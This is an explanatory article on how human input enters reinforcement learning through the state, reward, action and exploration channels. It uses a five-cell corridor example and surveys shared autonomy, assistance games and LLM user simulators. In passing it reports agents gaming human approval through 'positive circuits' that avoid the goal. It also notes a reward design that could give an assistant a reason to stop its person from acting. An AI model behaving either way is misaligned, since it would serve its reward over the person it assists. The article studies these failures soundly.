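# Ways Human Input Enters Reinforcement Learning: State, Reward, Action Choice and Exploration

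## What does a reinforcement-learning agent take in, and where can a person act on it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the outcome. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most total reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games, control robots and hold conversations.

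Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that a person has to specify an agent's states, actions and reward before it can learn at all. A person can also intervene through four channels while the agent is running. They can add to what the agent observes (the state channel), supply some or all of its reward (the reward channel), veto, recommend or replace its actions (the action channel), or steer which experiences it gathers (the exploration channel).

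### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states the agent can be in and A the set of actions it can take. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R gives the reward. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design among the things that can break this assumption. A human helper can also break it, for example by pressing a button less often when tired, if the state doesn't include the person's tiredness.

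A small corridor has all five parts. It has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and a robot starts in cell 1. Cell 0 is a hole, and falling in gives a reward of −10. Cell 4 is the goal, and reaching it gives +10. Either one ends the episode, which is one complete attempt. Every other move gives 0. The robot can go left or right, its moves always work, and the discount is 0.9.

The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state (or a probability for each action) is its policy, written π. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

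G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A robot that walks straight to the goal collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it first goes right and then back to cell 1, it takes five steps to reach the goal, and its return drops to about 6.56.

Most of what follows from this model runs through one quantity, the action value or Q-value. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return from every state, the Q-values satisfy Bellman's equation:

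Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of max Q∗(s′, ·)

Here s′ is the next state and max Q∗(s′, ·) is the largest Q-value in that state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

We can solve the equation for the corridor by working backwards from the goal. Going right from cell 3 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so its value is 10. Going right from cell 2 gives no reward but leads to cell 3, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right from cell 1 has a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The values for going left can be calculated the same way.

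| Cell | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 10 |

Moving left from cell 3 has a value of 8.1, even though it leads away from the goal, because the robot can turn round again. The optimal policy is to go right everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, uses a similar five-cell grid with a goal reward of 1 and no penalty at the other end. The move into that other end cell is therefore worth 0, and the remaining five values are one-tenth of the corridor's. In the corridor, discounting favours the shorter route. At γ = 1, every move except the fall would be worth 10, so the robot would have no reason to prefer that route. At γ = 0, only the moves into the two end cells would have a nonzero value.

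### Learning the values by trial and error

The robot does not start out with that table. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, builds it from experience. It keeps one entry per state and action, often starting at zero, and after each step it corrects the entry for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the error, which is the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the value stored in the table. The learning rate η sets how much of this error to correct. If the step ends the episode, the max term is zero.

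Suppose η = 1 and a robot happens to walk straight to the goal three times. The first walk changes only the entry for moving right in cell 3, which becomes 10. The earlier steps change nothing because they lead to cells whose entries are all still zero. Each further walk extends the reward's effect back one cell, so the entry for cell 2 becomes 9 on the second walk and the entry for cell 1 becomes 8.1 on the third.

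Somebody or something has to produce those walks. A robot that moves at random from cell 1 reaches the goal before the hole in only one episode out of four. A robot that always takes the action with the highest entry may settle on the first thing that worked and never try the alternatives. The agent therefore has to explore. A common method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the robot takes the action with the lower entry 5% of the time, and in cell 1 that move ends in the hole.

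How an algorithm treats these exploratory moves determines how it can use human input. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from experience gathered by another. Its update uses the maximum value over next actions, whatever the agent actually did next, so the experience can come from an old version of the agent, a log file or a human demonstration. SARSA, its closest on-policy relative, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns the value of the policy in use, including its exploratory moves. If ε stays at 0.1, Q-learning still converges to 8.1 for going right from cell 1, while SARSA converges to about 7.90 because its estimate includes the effect of exploratory moves later in the walk. An on-policy learner that shares control with a person would likewise estimate the value of the two acting together, which does not reliably predict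 how well it will do alone.

### One button, four routes

Now suppose a person beside the corridor can see the hole and has a single button. The robot is in cell 1 and about to go left when the person presses the button.

If the button is wired to the state channel, the press becomes part of the observation, so the robot observes "cell 1, pressed" instead of "cell 1". The press changes nothing else, and the robot may well still go left because it has to learn from experience how to use that information. If the button is wired to the reward channel, the press subtracts, for example, 5 from the step's reward, and the robot still falls but receives −15. On the action channel, the press stops the move left, either as a block, which keeps the robot in cell 1, or as a takeover, which sends it right. On the exploration channel, the press chooses the robot's trial move during training. The robot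 tries right, records "cell 1, right, reward 0, cell 2", and learns from that step as it would from any other, with the same objective.

These arrangements differ in whether the person's input changes which policy is optimal and whether the agent still needs the person after training.

| Channel | Can the input change which policy is optimal? | Does the trained agent still need the person? |
|---|---|---|
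| State | Yes, if the press carries information that the other observations lack | Yes, in the same case |
| Reward | Yes | No |
| Action | Yes, if the person keeps blocking a move that was optimal | Yes, unless the agent has also learned what the person was preventing |
| Exploration | No | No |

In the plain corridor, adding the person's button press to the state doesn't help, because the cell number already determines the best move. But suppose the hole and the goal swapped ends at random before each episode and only the person could see which was where. The best policy would then be to follow the button, and a robot without its person would have to guess. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) say that an agent could in theory treat all advice this way, as one more sensory input. They think it more practical to build in what the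 advice means than to make the agent discover it.

A person who wants cell 4 kept clear can act on the reward channel with a press that subtracts 20 whenever the robot enters that cell. The goal then gives a reward of −10, the same as the hole, so the best the robot can do is pace between them for a return of 0. Once those values are in the table, the robot will keep pacing even after the person leaves.

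The action channel is harder to classify. If the person always blocks left in cell 1, right is still the best move, so the optimal policy doesn't change. But if the robot isn't told about the block, it only observes that choosing left keeps it in cell 1 with a reward of 0, and Q-learning sets the value of left to 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The true value without the person is −10. The robot still prefers right, but its learned values don't reflect the hole, and any exploratory step left can drop it in once the person is gone.

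The two "no" answers for exploration hold only if the learner is off-policy and the guidance still lets it try every action often enough. The proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values assumes that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. It also covers only agents that store their values in a table. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that when a neural network replaces the table, off-policy data can make the estimates diverge. According to Taylor and colleagues, advice about actions also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as long as the advice eventually stops.

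Robotics researchers already treat the route by which human input reaches the agent as a design choice. *BEE* (2026), which trains robots with human interventions, describes earlier systems that give extra weight to the corrected stretches of a run and others that treat the same intervention as information about reward or value. *CueLearner* (2025) similarly separates methods that turn feedback into additional reward from methods in which a teacher steers an off-policy learner towards useful experience. One system can combine several routes. In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a person can supply actions, take some of the exploratory steps and add reward. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) instead sorts methods by the part of the learning algorithm that the feedback alters.

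### A program between the agent and its environment

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple model of where a person can act on an agent. It places a protocol program between the agent and the environment, so that every state, reward and action passes through the program. The agent is a function L, which takes a state and a reward and returns an action. The person is a function H, which takes whatever the designer chooses to show them (for example, the history so far and the action the agent proposes) and returns advice. The protocol program has the same inputs and output as the agent, and it calls L and H as needed.

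Each arrangement takes only a few lines of code. The program can pass the state and reward to the agent and return the action it chooses, or it can get the action from a person instead. It can also let the person change the reward before the agent receives it, or connect the agent to a simulator until the person judges the agent ready for the real environment.

A short loop implements a veto. The program gets an action from L and checks it against the person's judgement. If the person objects, the program sends nothing to the environment and returns the same state to the agent with a bad reward, and the agent has to choose again. In the corridor, the robot proposes left, the program returns "cell 1, −10", and with η = 1 Q-learning sets the value of left to −10 + 0.9 × 8.1 = −2.71. This is higher than the true value of −10 because the episode continues after the penalty, but it is far below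 8.1, so the robot has learned to avoid the hole without falling in. The agent gets no sign that a human produced the penalty. Abel and colleagues also prove that a person with roughly correct Q-values can veto in this way without ruling out the best action.

Altering three signals, singly or in combination, gives seven families of protocol. The signals do not exactly match the four channels. Abel and colleagues use "state manipulation" to mean giving the agent a simplified, processed or simulated state, whereas the state channel adds the person's own input to the observation. Their scheme has no separate signal for exploration, so a person has to guide it through the actions. However, L receives only a state and a reward, not a report of which action the program sent. Suppose the program swaps the robot's left for a right. The robot arrives in cell 2, and a Q-learner with no record of the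 swap credits left with 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is the value of right. If the program also reports the action it sent, the Q-learner can use the same step to update the value of right instead.

The framework treats the agent and the environment as black boxes, so it can work with any learning algorithm. But it also means the agent cannot ask questions, and the person cannot fit their advice to what the agent has yet to learn. Abel and colleagues used programs in place of people in their experiments because a real person would have had an enormous amount of work.

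### Labour, safety and skill

The amount of human work depends largely on how often the person has to attend. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), a study of human blocking, calculates the time required as the time per judgement multiplied by the number of judgements. Each judgement took about a tenth of a second, but oversight still lasted three to five hours per task, which implies more than 100,000 judgements. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee an agent on Atari video games for four hours. This prevented every catastrophe of a simple kind, but they calculated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of labour. For robots, Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "human bottleneck" in which supervisors must stay alert throughout and their fatigue limits how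 long training can run. Advice given up front can take far less time. Taylor and colleagues report that three minutes of human guidance saved an agent seven hours of learning in simulated soccer. The tasks are too different for these figures to rank the channels, and nobody in the soccer case was watching the agent to prevent catastrophes.

Only the action channel lets a person protect the robot from harmful moves from the start. A penalty on the reward channel arrives after the robot has fallen. A press on the state channel has no dependable effect until the robot has learned to respond to it. A person who picks only the exploratory moves can't stop the harmful ones the robot chooses because its own table, which is still wrong, rates them highest.

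The kind of input a person can give also depends on their abilities. In Taylor's example, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, and a layperson can still tell the agent whether it did well or badly. Taylor and colleagues expect suggested actions to help most when the agent can choose from many actions. They would use reward feedback when the environment reward is sparse and the decisions come too fast, or at too fine a level, for a person to make.

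## What does the agent learn when a person's actions are part of what it observes?

The state channel is useful in the version of the corridor where the two ends swap at random and only the person can see which end holds the goal. Alone in this corridor, a robot averages a return of 0 whichever way it walks.

Suppose the person has a lever that points left or right, and the robot observes the lever as well as its cell. Nobody tells the robot what the lever means. Its table now has one entry for each combination of cell, lever position and action, and Q-learning fills these in from experience. If the person always points at the goal, the robot learns a value of 10 for going left from "cell 1, lever left" and 8.1 for going right from "cell 1, lever right", so the average return is 9.05. A person who always pointed at the hole would be just as useful, because the robot would learn to go the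 other way. But if these two people changed places after training, the robot would walk into the hole every time, because it learned what the lever means when one particular person uses it.

In what roboticists call shared autonomy, a person and an agent together control one machine, such as a drone or a robot arm. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. The person's goal is hidden, and the agent infers it from the person's commands. Earlier systems had to know in advance how the machine moves, which goals are possible and how a person acts when pursuing each one. With that knowledge, an agent can calculate how likely each goal is and help before it is sure, for example by moving towards two likely goals at once.

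### Learning what a command means

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a system that needs none of this knowledge. At each step, the agent combines its sensor readings s and the person's command u into one observation, s̃ = (s, u). A neural network then estimates Q(s̃, a) for every action a.

The reward has two parts. Engineers write the first, which covers things any user would want, such as not flying too fast or tipping over. The second depends on the person's goal and usually comes at the end of an attempt, for example when the person presses a button to report success or failure. The agent never receives the goal, but the reward and the person's commands both depend on it, so the network can predict the reward better by learning what the commands imply about the goal.

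The agent doesn't simply take the action with the highest value. People steer by watching what their commands do, and they steer worse if the machine keeps ignoring them. Reddy and colleagues therefore let the agent carry out the action most similar to the command, as long as its value is close enough to the best one. An action a is acceptable if

Q(s̃, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α)(Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions in that situation. The tolerance α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 only the best action is acceptable, and at α = 1 every action is, so the person has full control.

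Adding a "stay" action to the original corridor, with the hole back in cell 0, illustrates the rule. In cell 1, staying delays the robot by one step and is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Each action's score is its value minus the value of the worst action, so left scores 0, stay scores 17.29 and right scores 18.1. Suppose the person commands left by mistake. With α = 0.1, an action needs a score of at least 16.29, so the robot stays, since that is the acceptable action closest to the command. With α = 0.02, the threshold rises to 17.74 and the robot goes right. Left becomes acceptable only at α = 1, when the robot obeys and falls into the hole. Because the rule decides whether the person's action goes ahead, the system uses the action channel as well as the state channel.

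The rule also explains the choice of Q-learning, an off-policy method, since the agent often takes an action it doesn't rate highest. Reddy and colleagues updated the network only between episodes because updates during play could make the controls lag.

The first test of the system used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site changes with each episode, and the agent's sensors don't report it. The players were three simulated humans. The laggy one played well but repeated its previous action 85% of the time. The noisy one played well but took random actions 30% of the time. The signalling one fired the side thrusters towards the site and ignored gravity.

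| Simulated human | Success alone | Success with agent | Crashes alone | Crashes with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Signalling | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

The agent alone succeeded in 2.6% of episodes and crashed in 15.6%, so the laggy and noisy pairs landed successfully far more often than either partner did alone. They still fell well short of the 72% success rate of an expert program that could see the site.

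Reddy and colleagues also trained agents with one simulated human and tested them with another. The signalling human needed an agent that had learned its code. An agent trained with that human succeeded in 46% of their test episodes together (the same pairing did much worse in the first experiment), while one trained with the laggy human never succeeded with the signalling human. The choice of training partner hardly mattered for the laggy human, because much of the help it needed was general flying skill. An agent trained with no partner succeeded with the laggy human 29% of the time, against 31% for one trained with that human.

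Twelve people then each played 30 episodes of the game alone and 30 with the agent, in varying order. The researchers first trained the agent without a person, then refined it on each player's data. They set α to 0.6 while the player was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise. Every player succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the agent (F(1,11) = 165 for successes and 260 for crashes, p < 0.0001 for both). The pairs succeeded more often than the agent alone, but also crashed more often. Players found the agent especially good at preventing crashes, but somewhat inconsistent, and thought it focused too much on steadying the craft at the expense of slowing its descent.

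In the second study, four people flew a real quadrotor. They had 30 seconds to land on a pad with the camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The agent knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film. α was 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the agent flew the drone only when no key was pressed. Over 20 flights in each condition, people again succeeded more often and crashed less often with the agent (F(1,3) = 44.1 and 62.3, p < 0.01 for both). Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because the study had only four participants.

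### Adding a correction to the command

Choosing the closest acceptable action requires a short list of actions to choose from. A robot arm can move by any amount in any direction. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, pointed out this limit, and also that Reddy and colleagues' agent needs new training for each task and a verdict from the user after each episode. Their own agent observes the command and adds a correction to it:

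action = human command + correction

Schaff and Walter train the agent to make the smallest corrections that keep its return above a set threshold. If the corrections didn't have to be small, the agent could avoid every collision by cancelling all the person's commands. The return covers only things that matter for any goal, such as not crashing, so the person can change destination without the agent having to know.

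In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an agent to help people operate a real robot arm by adding corrections to their commands. The tasks were fitting a gear between other gears, threading a nut onto a bolt and inserting a peg, all with less than a millimetre of clearance. The agent observes the arm, the objects and the person's command, and outputs a small change in position, rotation and grip. It trains in simulation, where it earns a reward for completing the task and loses reward for pressing too hard, tilting or making large corrections.

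Training in simulation requires a simulated human. Sha and colleagues built theirs from less than five minutes of recorded control, which could include failed attempts. This simulated human finds the recorded commands nearest to the arm's current position, orientation and grip. It picks one, favouring the closest, and replays the next 5 to 15 commands from that recording. It also adds occasional bursts of noise to expose the agent to situations just outside the recordings. Its commands always stay close to those the person gave, which keeps it stable when the agent moves the arm somewhere unfamiliar.

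In the user study, 12 novices did the gear or peg task and 4 experienced operators threaded nuts. Each person alternated between direct control and assisted control. Assistance raised success rates on all three tasks, by up to 30% in nut threading, and generally shortened completion times. Participants also reported less workload and more satisfaction. All 16 were male students aged 20 to 30. They were told to concentrate on coarse motions and leave the fine alignment to the agent, so the study doesn't show how well people would do if they had to work out this division of labour themselves.

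Sha and colleagues also tested agents with simulated humans that the agents hadn't trained with. The nut-threading results are the clearest because the score is the fraction of a 90-degree turn completed. In the table, the "replayed" human is the one described above. The "imitation" human is a neural network trained to copy the same kind of short recording. The other three are an expert program and versions of it with delays or noise.

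| Nut threading score | Delayed expert | Noisy expert | Expert | Imitation | Replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Agent trained with replayed human | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Agent trained with imitation human | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The two agents had the same learning algorithm and reward, and differed only in the simulated human they trained with. One reached 0.81 with its training partner, while the other learned nothing useful and made even the expert fail. The successful agent helped its training partner most, adding 0.65 to that human's score but only 0.13 to 0.45 to the scores of the others.

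Even these figures may overstate the agent's performance. Sha and colleagues trained the expert program on successful runs by their own agent, so three of the four unfamiliar partners had learned from behaviour the agent helped produce. On peg insertion, the agent lowered the expert's score from 0.99 to 0.93. The score measures distance from the target on a 15-centimetre scale, so 0.93 corresponds to an average distance of about a centimetre, but success required getting within 2.5 millimetres. The choice of simulated human also mattered for real people. Novices fitting gears succeeded more often and were faster with the agent trained on replayed commands than with the one trained on imitated commands.

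### Treating actions as evidence about a goal

The agents above react to the latest command, but earlier commands are informative too, especially when the person makes mistakes. Suppose that the ends of the corridor again swap at random, and that at each step the person points the lever at the goal with probability 0.8. The probability that the goal is on the left is 80% after one "left", 94% after two in a row, and 98% after three.

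A robot that always obeys the latest lever position has an average return of 6.28, while one that keeps count of left and right readings can average 6.68. When the lever first points left in cell 1, the counting robot steps right, away from an end that might be the hole, and collects more readings. It enters an end cell only when one direction leads by three readings. It waits because this raises its expected return, without any separate instruction to gather information.

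Reddy and colleagues accepted that past commands carry information, but they found in practice that an agent without memory did better on their tasks. Assistance games put the uncertainty at the centre of the problem instead. An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share one reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the assistant, and θ is the person's goal, which only the person knows. The person's policy depends on the state and on θ. The assistant's policy depends on everything the assistant has observed, including the person's past actions. If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant's best response is the policy that maximizes the expected shared reward.

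Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that finding this best response is the same as solving a POMDP in which the person's goal is a hidden part of the state and the person's behaviour is part of the environment. They contrasted assistance with reward learning, in which one module works out what the person wants and a second acts on the result.

In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. The robot doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs the same crust. An assistive robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A system that completes its learning before it acts can't plan this way, because the plan depends on an answer it will receive halfway through. Shah added that an assistive robot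 can limit itself to questions that affect its plans, and that it can start fetching bowls when it sees Alice collecting ingredients, within the same task.

An ideal assistant is hard to compute because it has to track the probability of every possible goal and plan for how each future observation would change those probabilities. Earlier assistance games typically had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a world based on the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

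Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra training signals, it contributed only 7.2% of the house. One of those signals rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which the researchers warn could give it a reason to stop the person from acting.

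The paper's own algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network uses the history to predict the finished house, the person's next action, and the assistant's options and their value. A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and pick a move. With the same simulated human as before, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158.

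The assistant also needed a good simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans with real players, who completed 42% of a house in five minutes. Two programs that only maximised reward completed 96% and 97% in that time but predicted players' next actions poorly. Three that imitated recordings of five players predicted actions well but completed only 13% to 18%, probably because small errors accumulated. The best compromise, which combined imitation with planning, completed 44%, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant.

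That assistant then worked with real people, who rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. They were impressed that when someone corrected it by removing one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way.

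An assistant's inferences depend on its assumptions about the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 study of assistance games, states that how the assistant's belief changes depends on the person's whole policy, since the same action means different things coming from different people. In the corridor, a robot that assumes the person is right 80% of the time is 98% sure after three readings of "left". If the person is actually right only 60% of the time, the true probability is 77%.

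### Conversations as the same problem

A chatbot faces a similar problem. Its response is an action, and the user's reply becomes part of its next observation. The user's first message may describe their aim badly, so the chatbot has to infer the rest. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that the usual training methods do little to encourage this. They reward one response at a time, which favours an immediate answer over a question that would lead to a better answer later.

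Wu and colleagues instead score each response by what happens after it. They take a conversation so far, add a candidate response and let a simulated human carry on the conversation with the model for a few turns. The simulated human is another language model that has a goal and instructions to behave like a typical user. The score for the response is the average reward of the resulting conversations:

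score = average of (task success + judged interactivity − length penalty)

Another language model judges the interactivity. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on these scores. They compared the trained model with the original, both with and without an instruction to the original to ask clarifying questions.

| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained on future turns |
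|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Compared with the model that had the extra instruction, the trained model improved by 18.5% on average. Its interactivity rating rose by more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 in document editing, but interactivity was also part of the reward it trained on. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with different assistants is therefore more informative. The trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent writing by 10.4%.

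The model had trained with a simulated human rather than with these people, and later work suggests that transfer from simulated to real people can't be taken for granted. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated humans and kept everything else the same. One simulated human was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The judges that supplied the reward had access to the user's aim, but the assistant observed only the conversation.

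The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, no better than chance, even though its reward had risen during training. The one trained with the model of real users won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the role-play version. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to role-playing models replying cooperatively and predictably, whereas real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated.

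More realistic role-play helped in a separate test on 1,024 tasks from real conversations. An assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the original 55.4% of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9%, and adding personalities such as "impatient" raised it to 61.3%. Training with the model of real users gave 68.4%. A larger version of that model raised this to 75%, while a larger role-player made no significant difference. The advantage over basic role-play was greatest in creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

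Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing model, and their assistant did help real people. The two studies had different tasks, rewards and starting models, so they don't show when role-play is good enough. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports that the choice of simulated human affects the finished assistant, and that simulators trained for the purpose gave the best results. But copying users' faults doesn't always help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies simulated humans who leave out information the task requires. None of the training schedules tested served such users better than training with users who gave fuller information.

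### When the person leaves or changes

Reddy and colleagues chose problems in which the agent still needs the person after training, because only the user knows the goal. This is a minor requirement for a chatbot, whose user is there anyway, but a robot arm would need a paid operator for every hour of work. Recordings of assisted operation can, however, be used to train a robot to work alone. Sha and colleagues trained a robot on successful assisted runs, and it inserted a gear in 9 of 20 attempts. A robot trained on the same number of successful unassisted runs never succeeded.

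A person who stays may not keep behaving as the agent learned to expect. In the quadrotor study, people flying alone gave commands at a steady rate. With the agent's help, they turned the camera towards the object first and then left most of the flying to the agent. The change was useful in that task because each partner did what it was better at, but the commands no longer looked like those of an unassisted pilot. Sha and colleagues assume in their simulated human that people act the same way with and without help. They name this as a limitation and suggest updating the simulated human as the real one adapts.

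In the corridor, a person who trusts the robot might attend less closely to the lever. If their accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the average return of a robot that obeys the latest reading drops from 6.28 to about 2.3, even though its policy hasn't changed.

More learning doesn't entirely solve this problem. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that meets the same person repeatedly and sees only their actions. They give efficient learning algorithms for this setting, even when the person's preferences change over time, but also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when the person adapts as well.

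## How does an agent learn when a person supplies the reward?

Suppose the robot's only reward in the corridor comes from a person, instead of the programmed +10 and −10. The person knows that cell 4 is the goal, watches the robot, and presses "good" or "bad", which the robot receives as +1 or −1.

The robot could use the presses in Q-learning as if they were rewards from the environment, but this can go wrong even with a careful trainer. Suppose the person presses "good" for every move right and nothing for a move left. Walking straight to the goal then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Walking to cell 3 and then pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever earns 5.74, because every second step brings another "good", so the robot learns to avoid the goal.

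Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops "positive circuits". Saying "bad" after each move left would break the loop in the corridor, but people tend to give more positive than negative feedback. A lower discount factor also helps, since pacing is worthwhile only if the factor is above about 0.62. Knox and Stone noticed that several earlier systems trained by human reward used discount factors of 0.7 or 0.75, whereas designers who program the reward rarely go below 0.9.

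Another remedy is to keep the task going after the robot reaches the goal. If the robot goes back to cell 1 and continues, always going right earns 1 per step forever. This gives a return of 10, which is higher than the return from pacing. Knox and Stone found that changing simple tasks this way reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, but the problem came back when the agent mostly updated its values for states close to its own position.

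### Approval as a verdict on each action

An agent that never adds up approval over time can't fall into such a loop. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method of this kind called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval the person will give for action a in state s. After each piece of feedback h, it corrects the prediction:

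Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + η [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The correction is the Q-learning update with a discount of 0, so it does not include the value of the next state.

TAMER doesn't estimate future rewards because the person's feedback already accounts for an action's long-term effects. For example, a person approves of going right in cell 1 because they know where it leads. They also give this feedback almost immediately, whereas an environment reward often arrives only at the end of a task, and the agent has to work out which earlier actions led to it.

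In the corridor, three presses are enough to teach the robot to go right everywhere. Suppose every prediction starts at 0, η = 1, and the robot goes left when two predictions tie. It first goes left, falls into the hole, and receives a "bad". In the next episode, it goes right from cell 1, tries left once in cell 2 and once in cell 3, and receives a "bad" each time. The robot needs no random exploration here, because disapproval pushes one action's prediction below another's. Knox and Stone warn that this isn't enough if the trainer doesn't know about a better action.

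TAMER agents learned quickly in Tetris and in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. But many agents that learned from the environment reward overtook them with more practice. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, attribute this pattern to human feedback, which carries more information than a typical environment reward but comes from people who make mistakes, accept low standards and get bored.

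People also take time to react, so a press refers to something the robot did a moment earlier. When steps are several seconds apart, the agent can credit the latest one. When steps come faster than about one a second, TAMER spreads each press over several recent steps and weights each step by the estimated probability that the person was reacting to it. TAMER typically treats all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely. If a robot takes a step every 0.2 seconds and a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit and the three before it get a third each. Some credit goes to the wrong steps, but the step the person meant usually gets some too.

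### Approval relative to what the agent usually does

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so the same action earns less approval later. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to +50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

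The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. For two rounds, each participant saw either a bad dog that walked across the green cells, an "alright" dog that took a detour round them, or a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants gave this feedback on its first step:

| Dog's behaviour in earlier rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
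|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. Feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback in the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both), although individual responses varied widely in all three groups.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore read feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the current policy's average:

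A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. In the original corridor, a robot might already go right from cells 2 and 3 but still be learning what to do in cell 1.

| Chance of going right in cell 1 | Average value | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.95 | 9.05 | −9.05 |
| 90% | 6.29 | 1.81 | −16.29 |
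| 99% | 7.92 | 0.18 | −17.92 |

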